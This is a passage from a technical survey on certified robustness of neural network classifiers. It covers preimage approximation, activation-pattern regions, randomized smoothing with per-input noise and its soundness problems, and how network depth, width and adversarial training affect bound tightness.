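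The method computes a linear bound on the whole domain, keeps the polytope where the bound is positive, and then splits the domain and repeats this on each piece. Bounds are tighter on smaller pieces, so the certified area grows. With linear relaxation, the example network gives:

| Pieces | Certified area | Share of the domain | Share of the preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | 2 | 12.5% | 18% |
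| Split at x1 = 0 | 8 | 50% | 74% |
| Right half also split at x2 = 0 | 9.6 | 60% | 88% |
| Both right-hand pieces also split on their unstable ReLU | 10.875 | 68% | 100% |

The first split is very effective. On the left half, the bound becomes −x1, which is positive everywhere except on the right edge. On the upper right quarter, the first ReLU is always on and only the second is unstable. The certified part there is the region where 10x1 + x2 < 5, which has a sloping side, unlike a box. Fixing the second ReLU as on or off then makes the bound exact.

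PREMAP, a research tool for preimage approximation, works this way on larger networks. It can split on input features or on ReLUs, and it prioritizes the pieces with the most uncovered volume. The polytopes are certified, but the share of the preimage they cover is normally estimated from random samples, since nobody knows the exact preimage of a large network. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the method is most practical with few input features or a small domain.

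INVPROP, another tool, over-approximates the preimage by computing a region guaranteed to contain every input with a given output. For the wrong class, this region contains all counterexamples, so every input outside it is certified. In the example network, every input of class B has x1 of at least 0.5. A single plane at x1 = 0.5 therefore certifies the part of the domain to its left, which is the same region as the best box.

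A high coverage share describes the network's behaviour across a domain more than its robustness at one input, because volume far from the reference input counts as much as volume next to it. After the first split, the reference input still lies on the edge of the certified region.

### Regions defined by activation patterns

Splitting on ReLUs produces polytopes within which certain neurons are always on or always off. Geng and colleagues use such conditions to define the region. An activation pattern requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest unspecified. The pattern can be built from a class's training examples by keeping the neurons that are in the same state for nearly all of them. It describes what members of the class have in common inside the network, so it can also cover new inputs far from any training example.

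Even when a box contains counterexamples, the part of it that follows a given activation pattern can be certifiable. The full domain of the example network contains many counterexamples, but the part where both ReLUs are off has an area of 6 and contains none. A pattern also makes verification easier, because every neuron it specifies is stable. If it specifies all of them, a linear program can find the smallest margin.

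A coarser pattern specifies fewer neurons, so it allows more inputs. Suppose x2 is limited to [−1.5, 1.5] in the example network. Requiring both ReLUs to be off gives an area of 4.875. If only the first has to be off, the second can rise almost to 3 without changing the prediction, and the area grows to 6. On the full domain, this coarser pattern fails, because the input (1, −2) has the first ReLU off and the second at 4. Each time a neuron is dropped, the region therefore needs a new proof, as it does when VeriX frees a feature. A neuron is redundant if the region can still be verified without it.

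Geng and colleagues search for minimal patterns by dropping neurons in this way. When verification takes too long, they also use gradients and adversarial examples to estimate which neurons matter. They found that patterns with a small fraction of the neurons were often sufficient and certified much larger regions than the most detailed patterns. But each dropped neuron can make another ReLU unstable, so the larger region is also harder to verify.

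The polytopes of Labbaf and colleagues may be closely related to these regions. They average 51 inequalities on a network with 50 hidden neurons and one rival class, and 209 on a network with 200 hidden neurons and nine rival classes. Both averages equal the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes, which is how many inequalities a full activation pattern with a positive margin would require.

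The main disadvantage of a pattern is that users have to run the network on a changed image to find out whether it is still in the region. An input can also lie very close to the edge of a large region. For example, the reference input (0, 0) satisfies the pattern with both ReLUs off, but any increase in x1, however small, turns at least one of them on. The region also depends on the network's weights, so retraining can change it even if the predictions stay the same.

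## Certifying regions for networks smoothed with random noise

The methods described so far follow a region through the network layer by layer, which takes too long on very large networks. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, needs only the network's predictions.

Let f be the original network, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature and predicts the class that f returns most often:

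g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c).

A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the vote shares by much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much. If class A receives a share of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, then g predicts A at every input within the Euclidean distance

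R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the worst case a single rival takes all the other votes, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the formula behind the average certified radius. For example, with noise of 0.5 and a share of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

To prove the two-class formula, Cohen and colleagues looked among all base classifiers that give A the share p for the one where this share falls fastest as the input moves. That classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move. If the boundary is at distance d from the input, A's share is Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the input a distance t towards the boundary lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which stays above one half until t reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Since this is the worst case, A keeps its majority up to that distance for every base classifier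 that gives it the share p.

The same argument shows that the formula is tight. For any longer move, a classifier with a flat boundary can match the observed vote shares and still change its prediction. Certifying a larger region therefore requires either different noise or more information than the vote shares at one input.

### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute the exact share for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

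1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on A's share that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate therefore holds with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, unlike the deterministic certificates in earlier sections. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the network assigns all n copies to the same class, the lower bound is only α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies that is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. A million copies would raise the limit only to 4.35σ.

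Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 such images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours and proposes a surrogate model that infers the radius instead. An inferred radius is a certificate only if it comes with a bound on its error. Ordinary predictions need far fewer noisy copies of the image than certification does. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program made a prediction in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12 percent of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent.

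### Whose certificate it is

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The following table shows results for the example network around (0, 0) at several noise levels, assuming the network's formula also applies outside [−2, 2]. The last column also assumes that the share of votes for A in the sample equals the share from the exact calculation.

| Noise σ | Share of A | Radius from the exact share | Radius from 100,000 copies |
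|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The network's own critical radius here is 0.75. At σ = 0.1 all copies agree, and the number of samples limits the certified radius. At σ = 2 the smoothing moves the decision boundary, so g switches to B at about x1 = 0.49. The region of class A is convex, and Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, cite earlier work showing that convex class regions shrink as the noise grows.

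At (0.6, 0) with σ = 2, class B receives 52 percent of the votes, which certifies B within a radius of 0.10. The original network predicts A on every input in that ball, so the certificate applies only to predictions made by the vote.

More noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues classified 67 percent of the images correctly at σ = 0.25 and certified 49 percent at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1 they certified 12 percent at a radius of 3, but accuracy fell to 44 percent. (A radius of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 of 255 levels each.) The base classifier also has to classify noisy inputs well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network was trained only on clean images.

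### A separate noise level for each feature

If feature i has its own noise level σᵢ, the certified region becomes an ellipsoid. Eiras and colleagues prove that the prediction holds for every change δ with

√(Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Dividing each feature by its σᵢ reduces this to the case where every feature has noise level 1. In the original coordinates, the certified region is an ellipsoid with semi-axes rσᵢ. For noise drawn uniformly from [−λᵢ, λᵢ], the region is a stretched cross-polytope, Σ|δᵢ|/λᵢ ≤ p_A − p_B.

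In the example network, noise of 0.25 in both inputs certifies a disc with a radius of 0.75 and an area of 1.77. Raising the noise in x2 to 0.6 hardly changes the vote, because x2 has little effect near the reference input. The factor r falls only from 3 to 2.98, and the region becomes an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.745 and 1.79 and an area of 4.19.

ANCER, the system by Eiras and colleagues, searches for such noise levels separately for every image. It maximizes the proxy radius, which measures volume, while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the best ball:

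maximize r · (∏σᵢ)^(1/n) subject to r · min σᵢ ≥ R*,

where r depends on all the σᵢ and R* is the largest radius that a single noise level achieves on this image. The ellipse above would fail this constraint by a hair, since 0.745 is less than 0.75. ANCER solves an easier version that adds κ · r · min σᵢ to the objective, with a constant κ, and only requires each σᵢ to be at least as large as the best single level. It works as follows:

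1. Find the best single noise level for the image and give it to every feature.
2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies, average its confidence scores, and estimate r from the two highest averages.
3. Follow the gradient of the objective with respect to all the σᵢ, and reset any σᵢ that has fallen below its starting value.
4. After 100 rounds of steps 2 and 3, fix the noise levels and certify with 100,000 new copies.

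Step 1 comes from *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020), which optimizes one noise level per image by gradient ascent on the radius formula. In both methods, the gradient has to pass through the network, so the search can't treat the network as a black box.

The table gives results for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise.

| Data and choice of noise | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Average radius | Average proxy radius |
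|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, not tuned per image | 51% | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-10, one level per image | 62% | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 77% | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, not tuned per image | 56% | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| ImageNet, one level per image | 59% | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| ImageNet, ANCER | 70% | 1.810 | 1.981 |

ANCER increased certification time on ImageNet by about a third, from 110 to 147 seconds per image. The gains were smaller for networks trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii during training. On CIFAR-10, ANCER raised these networks' average radius by 13 percent over using one noise level per image, but it certified fewer images at some radii.

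Oddly, the largest ball inside ANCER's ellipsoid is much larger than the ball found by searching for the best ball directly. A likely reason is that 3,072 separate noise levels give the optimizer many more ways to find noise under which the network predicts its class with high confidence. The optimizer may find different noise at a neighbouring input, so it is important to know what happens there.

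### Why choosing the noise per input endangers the guarantee

The radius formula compares the votes at two inputs under the same noise distribution. If the distribution is chosen separately for each input, the smoothed classifier at the second input differs from the one at the first, and the first input's certificate does not apply to it.

This can fail even in the example network. At (0.55, 0) with σ = 0.5, the formula certifies class A within a radius of 0.2, which includes (0.6, 0). But if the rule for choosing the noise assigns σ = 2 to (0.6, 0), the vote there goes to B, as calculated above. Moving the input by 0.05 then changes the prediction, even though the supposedly certified radius is 0.2.

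Applying the clean input's noise level to all its neighbours is sound, but a deployed system that receives an altered image has no access to the clean one. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about methods whose noise varies with the input and its perturbation.

Letting the noise level vary slowly between inputs doesn't help much either. Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much the noise levels at two inputs can differ before no certificate is possible, however close the inputs are. With a vote share of 0.999, the lower level must be at least 95.3 percent of the higher one on CIFAR-10 and 99.4 percent on ImageNet. The limits are this tight because the length of Gaussian noise is very predictable in many dimensions. With 3,072 features, noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, and noise at σ = 0.45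 has a length of about 24.9. A base classifier could therefore return A for the longer noise and B for the shorter, and a certificate based only on vote shares must hold even for such a classifier.

### A memory of earlier certificates

Alfarra and colleagues repair the guarantee by storing every input the system has processed, together with its prediction and its certified region. When a new input arrives, the system computes a prediction and a region as usual and then compares them with each stored entry that has a different prediction:

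- If the new input lies inside the stored region, the system returns the stored prediction and cuts the new region down to the part inside the stored one.
- If the new input lies outside but the two regions overlap, the system keeps the new prediction and shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

In the example, the memory contains (0.55, 0) with class A and a radius of 0.2. When the next input is (0.6, 0), the system returns A even though B won the vote. The new ball keeps its radius of 0.10 because the edge of the stored ball is 0.15 away from (0.6, 0).

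ANCER needs a modified version because ellipsoids are harder to handle. It abstains in the first case, since finding the largest ellipsoid inside another is difficult. For the second, it first checks whether balls drawn around the two ellipsoids overlap, and only then tests the ellipsoids themselves. If their centres are a and b and their semi-axes sᵢ and qᵢ, they are disjoint when some t between 0 and 1 gives

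Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)² / (sᵢ²/t + qᵢ²/(1 − t)) > 1.

If the test finds no such t, ANCER replaces the new ellipsoid with a ball small enough not to overlap the stored one, which can lose most of the volume.

The memory makes the combined system sound, but each prediction takes time proportional to the number of stored inputs, and two copies of the system that don't share a memory can contradict each other. Predictions also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If an attacker's version of an image arrives before the original, the memory preserves the attacker's class. Eiras and colleagues suggest resetting the memory whenever the model is updated, and consider ANCER suited to offline use.

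Alfarra and colleagues never found two images with different predictions and overlapping regions. Eiras and colleagues found only a few overlaps, and never a new image inside the stored region of an image with a different prediction. The memory therefore had little effect on either group's results. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare in practice, because test images lie far apart in pixel space, whereas an attacker would choose an input close to a stored one.

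### Certifying the choice of noise

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) is a newer method that needs no memory. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that choosing the noise level per input is sound as long as the level is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier, whose "classes" are the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1, selects the level for each image by vote. Its certified radius R₁ guarantees that all inputs within R₁ of the image get the same level. The main classifier then votes at that level and obtains a radius R₂. The final certified radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂, and each vote gets half of the permitted failure probability.

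The limits found by Súkeník and colleagues do not apply, because the noise does not vary within the ball. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly and certified at each radius, for the method and for fixed noise levels. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the main classifier for the chosen noise levels, while the networks with fixed noise were not fine-tuned.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Chosen per image |
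|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 70.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 45.3 |
| 0.75 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 25.2 | 34.2 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

No fixed noise level does well at both ends of the table, and the combined system comes fairly close to the best fixed level throughout. But for a single radius up to 1.25, the right fixed level is still better. On ImageNet, too, σ = 0.5 certified 52.4 percent of the images at a radius of 1, compared with 48.0 percent for the combined system. The earlier method Multiscale, which also adapts the noise to each input without a memory, reached 41.0 percent. The second vote raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

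### Discarding some of the votes

The formula also fails if the system ignores some of the noisy copies, such as those the network classifies with low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a counterexample with one input and σ = 1. The network returns class 0 for negative inputs and class 1 for positive ones. The system keeps only the copies that the network classifies with more than 90 percent confidence, which are those below −1 or above 1.

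At the input −0.1, 18.4 percent of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6 percent above 1, so class 0 has 57.6 percent of the remaining votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19. But at the input 0, only 0.1 away, the vote is tied by symmetry. The formula fails because the share of copies that the system keeps also changes as the input moves.

Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the calculation. With p_A = 0.184 and p_B = 0.136, the two-class formula gives ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which is exact. The correction needs no extra runs of the network and leaves the predictions unchanged. If the inputs the system keeps form a convex set, the original calculation is still valid. For some other sets, Khilji and colleagues use a bound on how widely the remaining copies spread to derive larger radii than the corrected count gives. They also tested an existing confidence filter and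 found verified label changes inside the radii that the uncorrected formula certifies.

### Combining overlapping certificates

Two certified balls that overlap must have the same prediction, so their union is also certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, use this to enlarge the ball around a given input. If an input at distance d has the certified radius R₂, its ball contains a ball of radius

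R₂ − d

around the original input. They search for the neighbour with the highest value by gradient ascent. A second neighbour can then cover the place where the first ball comes closest to the original input. A third variant takes into account that part of a ball may lie outside the valid pixel range, where no attack is possible.

They report larger radii for more than 80 percent of Tiny-ImageNet images (small photographs in 200 classes), with an average gain of about 5 percent. The simplest variant took 1.1 seconds per image instead of 0.12, and searches with two neighbours took 5.6 to 8 seconds.

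However, a single neighbour cannot improve on a radius computed from exact vote shares. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The exact radius therefore changes by at most the distance moved, so R₂ − d is at most R₁. Any gain from one neighbour, apart from the effect of the pixel range, must come from sampling error.

If 900 of 1,000 copies agree and α is 0.001, the cautious estimate of the radius is about 13 percent below the value for a share of exactly 0.9, which leaves plenty of room for such gains. As printed, the search keeps the best of many estimates without adjusting the confidence level, which raises the chance that the chosen estimate is too high. Certifying the chosen neighbour again with fresh copies would avoid this.

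Two neighbours on opposite sides of the original input can enlarge its certified radius. Suppose that radius is 1, and inputs half a unit away on either side each have a radius of 1.3. Each neighbour's ball alone guarantees a radius of only 0.8 around the original input, but their union guarantees √(1.3² − 0.5²) = 1.2. Using more than two neighbours is rarely worthwhile, because the remaining gap is a ring around the original input, and Cullen and colleagues note that the number of balls needed to close it grows exponentially with the dimension. The average gain of 5 percent includes both kinds of improvement, so the geometry probably contributes less than that.

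### Using more information about the base classifier

The base classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof, which has a flat boundary, is a very special case, and extra measurements can rule it out. One option is to average the network's confidence scores instead of counting votes. The radius formula still holds, because the bound on the slope applies to any function with values between 0 and 1. Whether the region grows depends on the network. If A wins every noisy copy with a score of 0.8, its vote share is 1 but its average score is 0.8, so averaging shrinks the region.

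*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows that the certified radius can be enlarged if the base classifier's score has a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change. In the worst case, the score then falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L instead of jumping. For σ = 1 and an average score of one half, a jump lets the smoothed score fall by 0.399 per unit of distance. With L = 0.5, the limit is 0.341, or 14 percent less. The resulting radius is never smaller than the standard one, but the gain disappears when L is large, as it is for most conventionally trained networks. The known bounds on L for these networks are also loose.

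The gradient of the smoothed classifier can help in a similar way. The flat boundary gives the steepest gradient possible for its vote share, so a shallower measured gradient rules out that boundary. Eiras and colleagues mention certificates of this kind, which are larger but have no closed formula. Another option, double sampling, also counts votes under a second noise distribution, and the worst-case classifier must match both counts.

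### Limits in high dimension

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies round balls. In n dimensions, the largest cube that fits inside a ball of radius R has a half-width of R/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the radius of 0.64 from the first example gives a half-width of 2.9 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the half-width is 0.4 levels, less than the smallest possible change to a pixel. Certifying 8 levels for that photograph with a vote share of 0.9 would require noise of about σ = 9.5, on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

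Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that any noise distribution that guarantees a cube of fixed half-width for all base classifiers must have a standard deviation that grows like √n in 99 percent of the pixels, so the noise eventually hides the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that no noise distribution that is independent and identical across pixels scales much better with the dimension than Gaussian noise.

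For Euclidean balls and Gaussian noise, the upper bound on the certified radius is about 5σ in any dimension n. The bound multiplies a factor of 5/√n by the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√n, so the dimension cancels. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which is unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name, cites this bound but concludes that the radius diminishes as n grows. The radius depends on how much noise the classifier tolerates, and Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more.

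The largest box inside an ellipsoid has half-widths of rσᵢ/√n, so ellipsoids lose the same factor of √n as balls. ANCER's average proxy radius of 1.98 on ImageNet therefore corresponds to a geometric mean half-width of 1.3 brightness levels. The 2025 and 2026 methods of Sun, Khilji and their colleagues also certify Euclidean balls and do not remove the limit for cubes.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states that this limit holds when the certificate uses only the probability of a correct classification under noise. One way to avoid the limit is to collect more information about the base classifier. Another is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding the noise, which *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists among the remedies that improve the guarantee in theory.

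## How depth, width and training change the size of certified regions

Two networks with the same accuracy can have certified regions of very different sizes. A region may be small because the decision boundary is close to the input, or because the verifier's bounds are loose on that network. Depth, width and training can affect both the distance to the boundary and the tightness of the bounds.

A few changes to the example network separate these effects. The table gives the half-width of the largest square around (0, 0) that each verifier can certify.

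| Network | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Score of class A raised from 3 to 3.5 | 0.583 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| Weights of x2 set to 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two mixing layers added at the start | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Four mixing layers added at the start | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Raising the score of class A moves the decision boundary outwards, so all three squares grow by a sixth. Setting the weights of x2 to 0 does not move the nearest point of the boundary, but it removes the terms that cancel, so both incomplete verifiers become exact. A mixing layer replaces the inputs with (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2. Two such layers in a row return the original inputs, so adding a pair does not change the network's predictions or the linear and exact results. However, each added pair halves the square that interval bounds can certify.

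### How fast interval bounds loosen

The mixing layer is the smallest case of a general construction. A Hadamard matrix H is an n-by-n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Let each layer multiply its input by W = H/√n, with no activation function. If every input has half-width ε, each output is a sum of n terms that can each reach ε/√n, so its half-width is

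n · ε/√n = √n · ε.

This is exact for one layer. But interval arithmetic then treats the n outputs as independent, so every further layer multiplies the half-width by √n again. After k layers it is

n^(k/2) · ε.

If H is symmetric, W times W is the identity matrix, so for even k the network returns its input unchanged and the true half-width is still ε. With 256 neurons per layer and eight layers, the interval bound is about 4.3 billion times too wide, and the radius it can certify is too small by the same factor.

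Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, trace this loss to the order of two operations. For a network of linear layers W₁ to Wₖ, they compare the exact half-widths of the outputs with the interval ones:

exact: |Wₖ ⋯ W₁| ε
interval: |Wₖ| ⋯ |W₁| ε

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. The exact formula multiplies the layers' matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the exact half-width to the interval half-width. It is 1 when interval bounds are exact, and n^(−k/2) for the Hadamard network with even k.

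Real networks start training with random weights, which also cancel, though less completely. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each entry of the product of two layers is a sum of n random terms, with an average absolute value of about √(2/π) · √n · s², compared with (2/π) · n · s² if every weight is replaced by its absolute value. The tightness is therefore about 1.25/√n, and each further layer multiplies it by roughly the same factor. With 200 neurons per layer, each extra layer makes the interval bounds about 11 times looser, and nine linear layers make them about 260 million times too wide. Mao and colleagues prove that tightness at initialization falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

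Width does not loosen interval bounds if no paths cancel. For two linear layers, the bounds are exact if and only if all paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. When both ReLUs of the example network are on, the two paths from x1 to their sum have weights 2 and 2, while the two from x2 have weights 1 and −1. The interval bound of 4a + 2b exceeds the true maximum of 4a only because the paths from x2 cancel. The same-sign condition is very restrictive because, if no weights are zero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d-by-d product can be chosen freely, which is 399 of 40,000 for d = 200.

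### Where linear relaxation loses precision

Linear relaxation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so it is exact on linear networks of any depth. It is also exact on ReLU networks when every ReLU is stable, because the upper and lower lines then both equal the ReLU.

Suppose the Hadamard network has ReLUs after each hidden layer and biases that set every hidden neuron to 1 at the reference input. For ε up to 1/√n, no neuron can fall below zero. Linear relaxation proves this layer by layer, and its final bound is exact. With interval bounds, second-layer neurons appear unstable once ε exceeds 1/n.

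At an unstable ReLU with input range from l to u, the upper line lies above the function by as much as

−lu/(u − l),

which is u/2 if the range is symmetric. Later layers inherit this excess. It widens their neurons' ranges, which enlarges the gaps there and can make further neurons appear unstable. Depth therefore also harms linear relaxation, though only through unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues' comparison with exact critical radii, in which the gap grew with depth, fits this explanation.

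Interval bounds can still be better than linear relaxation on small networks. Liu and colleagues compare the two on toy networks with two inputs that each vary by up to ε around the same value. The first network has a single hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 − x2). Its output lies between 0 and 2ε, which is what interval bounds give, while linear relaxation with parallel lines gives −ε to 2ε. A lower line with slope 0 would avoid the error. The second network adds another neuron, ReLU(x2 − x1). The true range of the sum is still 0 to 2ε, but interval bounds now give 0 to 4ε, while the parallel-line relaxation is exact because the two linear parts cancel.

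As a rough rule, interval bounds do better on shallow networks and on networks with very narrow layers, and linear relaxation does better on others. Interval bounds also do better when perturbations are large, because large perturbations increase the error of linear relaxation at each unstable ReLU. In tests on random networks with two hidden layers, the interval bounds loosened quickly as the layers became wider.

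### PARADE's results by network

Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with uniform shrinking on five networks that differ greatly in depth and size. The attack radius is the half-width of the cube in which they collected adversarial examples for the starting box.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Attack radius | Certified by uniform shrinking | Median images, uniform shrinking | Median images, PARADE |
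|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 8×200 | 9 | 1,610 | 0.045 | 41 of 53 | 10²⁴ | 10¹²¹ |
| Digits, ConvSmall | 3 | 3,604 | 0.12 | 31 of 32 | 10³³⁹ | 10⁴⁹⁴ |
| Digits, ConvBig | 6 | 48,064 | 0.05 | 15 of 29 | 10⁹ | 10¹³⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 3 | 4,852 | 0.006 | 28 of 44 | 10³⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁸⁶ |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 6 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 26 of 36 | 10³⁸⁰ | 10⁵⁷³ |

On the digits, uniform shrinking succeeded on 97 percent of the regions for the three-layer network but on only 77 and 52 percent for the deeper ones. On CIFAR-10, however, it succeeded more often for the deep network (72 percent) than for the shallow one (64 percent).

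The two deeper digit networks are also the ones on which PARADE converged only after uniform shrinking had reduced the verifier's shortfall from more than 1,000 to below 100. Dimitrov and colleagues conjecture that the cause was imprecision accumulated because of the networks' depth and width.

PARADE's failure suggests that the verifier's linear function became worse on smaller boxes, or that it was so low everywhere that no part of the box met PARADE's constraint. Either would be a sign of very loose bounds. A large shortfall alone would not have stopped PARADE, because if the function never became worse on a smaller box, reducing the shortfall to 1 would take at most 37 rounds from 1,000 and 30 from 100.

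The table is weak evidence for the conjecture, because several other things vary with depth. Dimitrov and colleagues chose each attack radius so that attacks would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the digit ConvSmall network needed the largest one, probably because its decision boundaries were farther away. A wider starting box also contains more brightness levels per pixel, which makes it easier to reach the 1,000 images that count as a success. PARADE's median region on ConvSmall allows about 3.0 times as many values per pixel as on 8×200, but the attack radius was also 2.7 times as large.

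The starting shortfalls are better evidence. The two networks with shortfalls above 1,000 had the smaller attack radii, which should have made their bounds tighter. But a shortfall also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies the shortfall by 10 without changing any prediction.

The number of neurons cannot be the main cause, since 8×200 has the fewest of the five networks. Depth is more plausible, but the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network is as deep as the digit one and has more neurons, and PARADE needed no preliminary shrinking there. However, that network is the only one of the five that was trained adversarially, and its attack radius was much smaller. A proper test would train networks that differ only in depth and compare them at the same radius.

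### Wider layers with the same training

Liu and colleagues come closer to such a test for width. They trained digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 100, 300 or 500 neurons, using both conventional and adversarial training for each width. The table gives the average half-width of the certified cube and the geometric mean half-width of the non-uniform box, with pixels scaled to [−1, 1].

| Neurons per layer | Cube, conventional | Box, conventional | Cube, adversarial | Box, adversarial |
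|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 0.0692 | 0.1678 |
| 300 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 0.0507 | 0.1404 |
| 500 | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 0.0436 | 0.1167 |

Widening the networks made almost no difference with conventional training, where the cube grew by 8 percent. With adversarial training, the cube shrank by 37 percent and the box by 30 percent. Each setting has only one network, so the 8 percent growth may be chance, but the decline with adversarial training is steady enough that it probably reflects a real effect. Without exact radii, one cannot tell whether the wider networks were less robust or just harder to verify.

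Certified regions could shrink on wider networks because linear relaxation becomes looser or because the decision boundaries are closer. MaRVeL's results help separate these causes, because Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured cubes with both linear relaxation and a MILP verifier. They compared two hidden layers of 50 neurons with two of 100 for PDF files and digits, and with two of 250 for clothing images. On the wider networks, the MILP cubes were 26, 7 and 58 percent smaller, respectively, and the linear ones were 13, 17 and 58 percent smaller. If looser relaxation were the main cause, the MILP cubes should have shrunk much less. The decision boundaries were therefore probably closer on the wider networks. This is less certain for the clothing images, because the verifier encoded only 200 of the 250 neurons in each layer exactly.

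MaRVeL's non-uniform boxes shrank even more, by 56, 49 and 81 percent. The one-hour limit does not seem to be the reason, because Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report shorter average running times on all three wider networks.

Their convolutional networks also differ in depth. On clothing images, the MILP cube had a diameter of 0.016 with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and 0.009 with three of each. On CIFAR-10, both cubes had a diameter of 0.003, although the deeper network had nearly four times as many neurons. The verifier relaxes most neurons when a network has thousands of them, so these figures again reflect both effects.

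### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses an attack to search a small region around each training image for the input with the highest loss, then trains the network on that input. This moves decision boundaries away from the training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training multiplied the half-width of the certified cube by 2.3 for the narrowest network and by 1.4 for the widest. The non-uniform boxes grew more, by factors of 4.8 and 3.2. On one image, some half-widths reached 0.4, four times the largest change used in training. Liu and colleagues infer that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to those features, so the network has largely stopped using them.

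The true regions seem to grow too. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared conventionally and adversarially trained networks for digits and clothing. With both kinds of verifier, the boxes were larger for the adversarially trained networks.

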